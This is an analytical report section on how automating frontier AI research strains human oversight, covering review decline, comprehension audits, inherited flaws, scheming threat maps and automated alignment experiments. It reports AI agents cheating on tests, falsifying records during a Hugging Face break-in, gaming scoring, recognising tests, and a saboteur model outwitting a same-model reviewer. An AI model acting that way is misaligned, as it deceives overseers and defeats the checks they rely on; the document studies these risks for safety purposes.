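The developers' wording mixes what AI can do with what companies use it for. Google's automation level concerns a model that "can" do the work, while its acceleration level requires that people have used the model and that progress has sped up. Anthropic likewise has one test for whether its models could replace its researchers and another for the pace of progress.

A company might have a model that could do most of its research but not use it that way. The model may cost too much to run. Under Anthropic's allowance of five times the cost, such a model would count as a substitute for the staff, but the company might prefer the cheaper staff. Research agents also need chips that experiments and paying customers could use. Managers may not trust the results, or may choose to keep people involved. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI says it wants to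 build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of the "self-improvement loop". If it succeeded at both, its AI might pass the 25% test while every researcher kept their job.

A company that feared falling behind might also give whole projects to agents that could not do them well. Its progress would suffer, and it would fail a removal test, but AI would be doing most of the research and people might have stopped checking it.

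The argument that oversight will fall behind depends on the model being used. A model that could do all the research but sits idle produces nothing for overseers to check. If it works only as fast as people approve each step, overseers keep up, although the research may be slow. In both cases the developer can still refuse to hand over more of the work, so it hasn't lost its means of reducing the risk. The claim that ability alone closes the window therefore needs a further premise, that this developer or a rival will use the ability before anyone can prevent it. Kokotajlo's example of the confined agent relies on a similar premise about rival developers. The premise may well be true of the AI industry, but it is a claim about competition and needs its own evidence.

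Governments have more reason to watch ability. A company that already has the chips can go from a capable model to wide use by starting more copies, perhaps within days, and it may not tell outsiders. Legislatures act too slowly to wait until automation visibly changes the pace of progress. Evidence of ability suggests that the window may close soon, but even that evidence may come too late for them to act.

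The definition should therefore say that the window closes when AI is doing most frontier AI research, rather than when it becomes able to. Removal tests measure what AI could do if people left, so they are better suited to giving a warning. The research speed-up and AI's share of the work measure what is already happening. The speed-up shows the pace that overseers have to match, and the share gives a rough idea of how much of the research people no longer do themselves. Neither is enough alone, because people could closely supervise AI that did 90% of the work at an ordinary pace, and a large speed-up could come from tools that people direct at every step.

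If developers use each new ability immediately, AI will start doing most frontier AI research almost as soon as it can, so the usual phrase "can do most frontier AI research" is accurate enough. But if a developer waits six months before using an AI that can do this work, and its competitors do not overtake it, those six months are still part of the warning window.

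## How human review falls behind automated research

The case for defining the point of no return as the automation of AI research depends on human reviewers falling behind. AI produces more work than they can read, so they read a smaller share of it or read it less carefully. They understand less of what they approve and come to rely on other AI systems to check it. Eventually, a few people may be in charge of research that nobody follows in detail.

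Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a July 2025 workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed this problem. They concluded that human oversight would probably decline as AI took on more of the research. People could still supervise the research closely in principle, but it would produce less that they could easily understand, and competition between companies would leave less time to review it. Because the decline would come partly from competition, a company that accepted slower progress could avoid some of it.

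### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, such as by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company's oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools it could use for oversight. Capacity does not close the gap unless the company uses it. OpenAI, for example, had not used its monitoring software on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

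Automating AI research increases the need for oversight because AI systems work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions to check. They may also make more mistakes or cheat on their tasks. If progress speeds up, each decision also carries more risk, since the next model a company chooses to build may be a much larger step up from the last one.

Automation can also increase a company's capacity for oversight. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. AI agents leave detailed logs, and the company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. AI can help build better monitoring tools, and if it becomes more reliable than people, its work will need less checking. But the company may use the time it saves to make models more capable, which increases the need for oversight.

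The oversight gap has no unit of measurement. Chan and colleagues discuss changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay to accept for greater safety. They propose 14 metrics. Six mainly track the extent of automation and the pace of progress: AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and with human-AI teams, gains in computing efficiency, staff surveys on productivity, the division of computing power among activities, and computing's share of research spending. The other eight bear more directly on oversight.

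| Metric | What a company would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its checks catch an AI that it has told to sabotage research | Does not show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| Misalignment evaluations | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| High-stakes decisions | How much AI shapes choices such as starting a training run | Relies on staff's own judgement |
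| Researchers' time | Hours that staff spend reviewing AI's work | Hours do not show how closely they read |
| Oversight retrospectives | How many AI outputs prove defective, and who had reviewed them | Counts only the defects that somebody finds |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | AI may hide its attempts |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Changes for many other reasons |
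| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Only the retrospectives track the gap itself. A company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses, record what kind of review each had received, and count the defects found later. If defects became more common while the amount of review stayed the same, the need for oversight would have grown. But the company has to wait for the defects to appear. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics describe automation that has already happened, and that there may be much less time left to intervene once a worrying trend is visible. The metrics are more useful for measuring how far review has fallen behind than for predicting that it will.

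### More work for the same readers

Suppose a company makes 100 code changes a week, and its staff can carefully read 100 a week. Its output then grows eightfold, the rise in code per engineer that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives for mid-2026 compared with 2021–2025. If the staff can still read only 100 changes a week, they can read one eighth of the 800 the company now makes.

If output grows but staff can't review more changes than before, the number of missed errors grows faster than the output. If a team produces 100 changes a week, ten of them contain a serious bug, and careful reviewers find six of those bugs, then four get through. If output grows to 800 changes a week at the same bug rate, there are 80 bugs. The staff still review only 100 changes, so they see ten of the bugs and find six. The other 74 get through, more than 18 times as many as before, while output has grown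 eightfold.

The company could instead ask its staff to look at all 800 changes and spend an eighth as much time on each. Its records would then show that a person had reviewed every change. This second outcome is closer to what has happened in open-source software, where anyone can inspect both the code and the discussion of it.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. For each accepted change, they checked whether a person other than its author had reviewed it and counted human reviewers' comments on particular lines. They treated 42 high-volume accounts separately, each with at least 300 changes accepted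 in a single quarter.

| Accepted changes | Share that a person reviewed | Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 4.0 |
| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 |

People still review most changes. Across all accounts, the share reviewed by a person fell from 76% to 68%, largely because the high-volume accounts were submitting more. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell more sharply, to 46% of the early-2024 rate on changes with no detected AI. On changes with detected AI, they were at 36% of that rate.

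In the monthly figures, reviewed changes with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on each fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Comments per line therefore fell mostly because changes got longer. AI-assisted changes were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also drew about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to give a change roughly the same attention whatever its size, so the review each line gets can decrease without anyone deciding to reduce it.

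Comments are an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and AI tools may now fix small errors before a person sees the code. The comparison over time also has no control group. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI in only 17% of the changes submitted in the last quarter, but many tools leave no trace, so some of the "no AI" changes were certainly AI-assisted. The fall in review of the high-volume accounts is also less certain than it looks, because people still reviewed 44% of those accounts' changes in June 2026 in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

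Code review at a frontier developer could be better or worse than in these projects. The developer can pay people to review code and require them to do it, but AI writes much more of its code, and it has competitors to stay ahead of. The open-source figures make it plausible that review has declined inside the companies too, but they can't show by how much. They also cover only code, whereas much of frontier AI research consists of choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

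### Understanding less of what they approve

People who do less of the work themselves may also become worse at judging it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

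The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because it had to deal with more errors. The typical participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it.

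Scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, which took 22 minutes, and they scored 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that a company could keep using AI and preserve some understanding by changing how its researchers work with it.

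The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts lose what they already know. Senior researchers at a frontier developer understand their field far better than these participants understood Trio. But when an agent builds a new training system overnight, even an expert starts out unfamiliar with it, and the experiment is a fair model of that situation. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be greater with agents, because they require less involvement from users than a chat assistant does.

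Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person in a given role must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. To meet it, the person must be able to find errors in an answer that sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone more senior. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another.

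People can meet the standard without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer, for example, may forget the details of a language as long as they know what the program relies on and how it could fail. Lin and colleagues would test this without AI assistance, for instance by planting a bug and asking the programmer to diagnose it. A programmer who can only hand the problem back to the AI no longer meets the standard. The employer should then redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

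Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses suddenly. Normally the AI makes up for whatever its supervisors have forgotten, so nothing seems wrong until something unusual happens and nobody can explain it. More reliable AI might make this worse, because people get less practice when failures are rare. The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues don't measure where the threshold lies or how sharp it is. If understanding instead declines gradually, any cutoff for adequate understanding will be partly arbitrary, like Cotra's 25% figure for full automation.

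Falling below such a threshold would not by itself close the warning window. A company that noticed could stop, let its staff study what the agents had built, and start again. The loss becomes permanent only if the company has too much to lose by stopping, or if the people who remain can no longer catch up.

### AI that checks AI

Companies have responded to the volume of code by having AI review it as well. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on its Claude models checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before the change can go through. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users.

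In the example above, an automated reviewer that catches a third of all bugs finds about 27 of the 80. If the staff then read one eighth of the changes, as before, they find about four more, and 49 get through. That is much better than 74, but still 12 times the original four. To get back to four, the automated reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the bugs.

A less demanding goal is to keep the proportion of faulty changes the same. The company would then accept 32 missed bugs a week among 800 changes, and the reviewer would need to catch about 57% of the bugs. That may be good enough for a website, but it is less reassuring if one missed flaw in a training system could affect every later model.

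The automated reviewer could also help the staff choose what to read. If half the bugs were in the eighth of the changes that it rated riskiest, staff who read those changes would find 24 bugs instead of six. The benefit depends on how accurately the AI rates risk, and people would rarely look at the changes it rated safe.

The reviewer's true catch rate could be higher or lower than in Anthropic's test. The bugs in the test had all survived whatever checks existed at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer may catch well over a third of ordinary bugs. But human engineers wrote that code, and when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. The test also concerned faults on a website, which eventually cause incidents that people notice, whereas an experiment that leads researchers to the wrong conclusion may cause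 no incident.

The test also does not show how the reviewer would handle sabotage. A model hiding a flaw could predict much of the behavior of a reviewer based on the same model, and the reviewer might even share its aims. The red-teaming experiments that Chan and colleagues propose would give better evidence because they measure how often the checks catch an AI that is trying to get past them.

Some researchers say they now rarely read the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are two people's impressions rather than a survey, but they come from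 inside a frontier developer, which the open-source figures don't cover.

Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code that computers run. They write in more convenient languages, and a program called a compiler translates their code. Chan and colleagues use compilers to show how automation can help people control more complex software. However, a compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes errors, while an AI agent has to interpret what a person wants and may satisfy the wording of a request while defeating its purpose. People can reasonably stop reading an AI's work once they have as much evidence of its reliability as they have for compilers, and a catch rate of a third falls far short of that.

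### Fewer people with authority

A large research staff provides a kind of oversight. Hundreds of people see parts of the work, and any of them can object to a dangerous project, refuse to join it, or warn others. When AI does the work, the company needs fewer researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could then decide whether to build and release dangerous systems, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

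Outsiders may lose influence at the same time. Toner and colleagues point out that faster research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. Regulators, independent researchers and the public would then judge the company by models it had already surpassed. In the most extreme case, AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world.

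This is the most speculative part of the mechanism. As AI takes over other research tasks, people may become more valuable, because the tasks only they can do will limit how fast the rest of the work can go. A company might therefore keep all its researchers, or hire more, until automation is nearly complete. Headcount is also a poor measure of how much authority people have. A company could employ a thousand researchers and still let its agents start large experiments without asking any of them, so the lists of what agents are permitted to do may give an earlier sign than headcount that control is shifting.

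If a small group controlled the research, the company's employees and the government could run out of time to act on warning signs while the company's leaders could still stop the research.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the research they are responsible for, and stopping work that fails the test. They say no published safety regime for frontier developers makes continued development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. In their comprehension audits, independent examiners would choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people who directed it and accepted the results. Those people would be accountable for all of the research, however much of it AI had done.

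The examination would resemble the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. It would last up to about 90 minutes, and the team would have too little notice to study for it. The team could use AI to find and display files during the meeting, but not to analyse them or to produce answers. At least one person present would have to be able to answer on each important aspect:

- The team would need a thorough understanding of the design, of how the software behaves, including when it fails, and of the reasons for the main decisions.
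- It would need a good familiarity with the findings and the analysis behind them.
- It would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field in general understands.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose software tests different versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and says the software leaves out any test that stops early. When the examiner asks to see where this happens, the team discovers that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the others. So the software could have chosen a version whose test never finished, and nobody knows whether it ever has. The team fails the examination despite having perfect review records.

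A team can pass an audit even if it admits that it can't explain a result. In a companion example, an engineer can't say what caused a strange result but can list the likely causes and explain the decision to move on. The examiners criticise the team's methods but pass it, because the audits are meant to detect work that nobody understands, and people who understand their work can still make poor scientific judgements.

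After a failure, the company would have to pause work on whatever depended on the research and could not release it, even for internal use, until the team had fixed the problem and shown the examiners that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. The team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, so that people have less reason to bluff.

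Examiners could not audit every project, so they would rely partly on random samples. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but examiners would need some other reason to pick a dangerous project if it were the only one that nobody understood.

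No frontier developer has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the examiners' time and 150 hours of the company's. If the pilot found few problems, it would be hard to tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Staff might also cheat. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced the figure to about 25%. Cheating should be harder in a supervised meeting than in an online study.

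Qualified examiners are also scarce. They would need to know as much as the company's own experts, and few such people work outside the companies. Those who do often depend on the companies for access or income. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

A company that took the audits seriously would also have to limit its research to a pace its people could follow, which is the purpose of the proposal. Competition threatens the proposal because, if understanding the work takes longer than producing it, a company that enforces the rule will fall behind one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues therefore think rules binding all the leading developers would be the strongest protection.

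The exemption for the inner workings of models is harder to fix. It is necessary because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so a stricter standard would fail every team. But misalignment may arise in those inner workings. A team could explain every line of its training code and pass the audit without knowing what aims its new model had learned.

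## How flaws can pass from one AI generation to the next

An AI system that never leaves its developer's computers can still influence later systems by helping to make them. A new model gets its behaviour from its training data and from rewards, the scores it is trained to increase. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at the leading companies write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply rewards. They also help run the tests on new models and summarise the results. People still set the overall direction and approve the major decisions.

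A flaw can enter at any of these points. If an agent filters out the wrong documents, the next model learns from a skewed collection. If the agent gives high scores to bad answers, the next model learns to produce them. If the agent also misreads the test results, people may not find out. The new model then does the same jobs for its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it and is more capable than they were.

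Flaws could pass from one AI generation to the next by accident, or because a misaligned system was trying to pass them on. An accidental flaw may be hard to find, but no system is trying to hide it.

### Accidental inheritance

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The main cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward unintentionally tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Answers written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

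The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. Companies reuse models' answers as training examples, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

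Goblins are easy to notice, and users complained early on about the model's manner, but OpenAI still needed a few months to find the cause, partly because the first increase didn't look alarming. Such a delay matters more when development is faster. If a company takes four months to trace a flaw, at most one new model starts training with it when the company starts one every six months, compared with about four when it starts one every month.

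A trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train another model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes starts bringing up cats too. Nobody could find the problem by searching the data for cats. But the effect may not matter much for frontier models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting a model through a small set of added weights.

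A mistaken judgement about safety would be more serious than an odd habit. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate how likely the next is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts the new agents to work, including on the estimate for their successors. The researchers argue that this plan could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

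Flaws can pass from one AI generation to the next partly because nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it. Training agents to win human approval may make their errors harder to see, since it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

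Evidence from several tests is also difficult to combine. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it one time in five. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, so a large body of research by AI may contain much less independent evidence than it seems to.

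In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this because a company might release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is too pessimistic about flaws that show up in everyday use, as the goblins did, but it is more convincing for flaws that would appear only when a model had an opportunity to do serious damage.

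Whether flaws accumulate depends on how often people remove them as well as on how often new ones appear. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a certain flaw if its predecessor lacked it, and a 45% chance of losing it if its predecessor had it. In the long run, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, of generations will have the flaw. If human review declines and the chance of losing the flaw falls to 5%, half of generations will have it, even though the chance of acquiring it is still 5%.

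### Deliberate influence

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers the deliberate path, in which an AI system itself takes the actions that lead to loss of control. The map applies to a highly capable, misaligned system that its developer uses for AI research and that is inclined to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims the developer did not intend.

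The first condition is almost certainly met, since the leading companies openly say they use AI this way. But its importance depends on the job the AI does. An agent that fixes isolated bugs has much less influence over the next model than one that prepares its training data.

It is less clear how capable the system would have to be. Apollo Research assumes that it can carry out certain detailed actions, but not that it can do everything perfectly or unnoticed. The system's influence would also have to survive any later filtering, training and testing. In May 2026, METR judged that rogue deployments would not survive a thorough investigation, which suggests that the agents of the time would have struggled to sustain such an effort, at least if people were looking for it.

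The inclination to scheme is the most uncertain condition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted covertly and falsified records, but METR traced the attack to their efforts to pass a test. An agent may cheat for a score without having any goal for its successors. A system that had such a goal would try to look normal, so normal behaviour is weak evidence that a system doesn't have one.

Tests are also weak evidence if models recognise them. According to company figures collected in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of test transcripts. Tools that examine the model's internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 29%. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately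 trained to be misaligned. These findings make a clean test result less reassuring, though they don't show that any production model is scheming.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview lists weakening safety research and tampering with future models' training data among the ways a model could contribute to serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic has also acknowledged errors in its own training, monitoring and evaluation, which it said reflect a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models", according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

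The conditions are correlated, because a company gives more research work to a more capable model, and such a model would also be better at concealment. Someone who estimated each probability separately and multiplied them could therefore underestimate the risk.

Even a deliberate flaw would leave some time to respond to warnings. A developer today can go back to an earlier model, retrain, or pause. Lermen fears that a misaligned system far more capable than people could prevent all three. Before that point, the developer needs an older model without the flaw and enough evidence to identify it.

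### Capability research is easier to score

Faster safety research might find these flaws in time, but Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more. An agent trying to improve a model's coding can test each idea on problems with known answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable test of whether a model would avoid deceiving people or seeking power. Alignment researchers also have to settle conceptual questions, such as what a model should do when its overseers give it conflicting instructions.

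The problem also affects oversight. If people can't read all of the research, they need a trustworthy AI to check it, but making such an AI is one of the goals of alignment research.

The speed-up formula from the discussion of automation measures shows how large the difference could be. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people on tasks with clear scores and doesn't help with the rest. If such tasks make up 90% of capability research and 50% of alignment research, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. These shares are invented, though, and a company could respond by moving more people to the tasks AI does badly.

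Lermen also overstates how reliable capability scores are. He writes that a model cannot fake high performance, but the Hugging Face break-in began with agents trying to cheat on a capability test. A company also can't tell from scores which expensive training run to attempt next. Capabilities are still easier to check than aims, because a company that misjudges a model's coding ability will probably find out when customers use the model, while a mistake about its aims could stay hidden for much longer.

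### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which tested how well AI agents could do alignment research on their own. The agents studied how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The experiment used two small open models from Alibaba. The weak model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model had to learn as much as it could from them.

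They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's score, *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, *S* would be 64.6% if the strong model recovered 23% of the gap and 79.4% if it recovered 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing findings on a forum. They recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

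The agents had an advantage because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so fit their methods to the test. Some also tried to game the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they found. A fairer measure is how well the methods worked on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second method tested recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

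Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models but improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of getting judgements from the larger model. The result shows that success on small models may not carry over to larger ones, but they tested only one idea.

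People chose the problem, built the datasets, decided what counted as success and gave each agent a different rough starting point. Without the different starting points, the agents settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a person played, which understates what people contributed.

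The experiment supports both sides. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score, as Lermen's argument would predict. But the experiment also shows that researchers can reframe some alignment problems to have such a score. The hard part is then designing evaluations that agents can't game, and people could spend more time on that if agents did the rest.

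### Training a stronger successor

An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas.

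Chen and colleagues then reversed the usual order by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is better evidence than the April trial provided that automated alignment research can work on a production model. However, the score covers only the ten problems, and it comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

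In the trial, one model also shaped its successor, since Sonnet 5 chose the training data. In this case people could have checked its choices. The winning set had about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in a 40-hour week at a minute each.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, and none of the reported methods came from those attempts. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic warns that the monitoring might work less well on future models. Chen and colleagues also expect the remaining problems to take longer to study. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The researchers worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. Another version of the study has a more cautious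 title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Redirecting AI labour to safety

Cotra thinks automated safety research could keep pace if companies made it a priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she described a plan for companies close to automating AI research to move much of their AI labour from building better models to protecting people from them. The AIs would help align and control the next generation, which would help with the one after that. This AI labour would also go towards defending against cyberattacks and pandemics, and helping people make decisions together. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their safety plans.

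If the plan works, the automation of AI research could begin the most productive period for safety work instead of closing the warning window. Cotra says this requires a period when AI can transform safety research but is not yet uncontrollable. People would have to notice the period approaching, and it would have to last at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, there would be no time to redirect anything.

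The agents would also need skills beyond AI research. Cotra is fairly hopeful about technical safety work, much of which resembles the machine learning research that AI already does well. She is less confident about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy. Companies could use their agents to train models for those subjects, but that would take some of the available time.

People would also have to be able to trust the results. Cotra accepts that a misaligned AI would have a reason to sabotage research into its own alignment, and points out that it would have a similar reason to do poor work on any defence that made a takeover harder. She hopes that close monitoring and restrictions can get useful work out of early systems that people don't fully trust. But checking everything slows the work down, and the AI may gain the power to take over if people stop checking. Bowkis and colleagues argue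 that even honest agents could produce convincing but mistaken safety research, a problem that monitoring for sabotage would not solve.

Cotra thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that companies won't redirect enough labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable AI workers might assign only 100 of them to safety research. That could be more safety research than it had ever done, but it would be 0.1% of its AI workforce, while the rest made the models more capable. No company has committed to a particular share, and each would be under pressure from competitors.

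*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that companies have not published detailed plans for automating alignment research. It accepts that such a plan might work if companies had one and were much more cautious than the AI field is today.

Cotra does not see the plan as a substitute for slowing down. If AI were on course to go from automating its own research to vastly superhuman ability in one year, she would want the change to take ten years or more. Redirecting AI labour is partly a way to slow down, because a company can choose how much of that labour goes to further capability research, from none to all. A law requiring half of computing power to go to safety would be hard to enforce, since regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide which projects counted. Cotra would like companies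 to raise safety's share steadily as their models improve, so that they don't have to switch suddenly when competition is most intense.

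## How much AI research is automated in 2026

How soon companies would have to redirect their AI labour depends on how much of the research AI already does, and the figures for 2026 vary widely with the measure. In May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but Anthropic rated them as leading only 12% of its research and development work.

### AI's share of the work

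Anthropic published the 80% figure in June in an account of its own automation. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. A line of code counts the same whether Claude worked out what to build or an engineer specified it in detail.

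In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader index. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted them into 378 kinds, such as designing experiments or fixing a broken training run. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

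The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, AI helps people think, but people decide. At level 4, called "AI leads", a person makes a high-level request, AI does most of the task, and a person approves the result. At level 5, AI does everything. Tasks on which AI only assists or collaborates with people fall below level 4.

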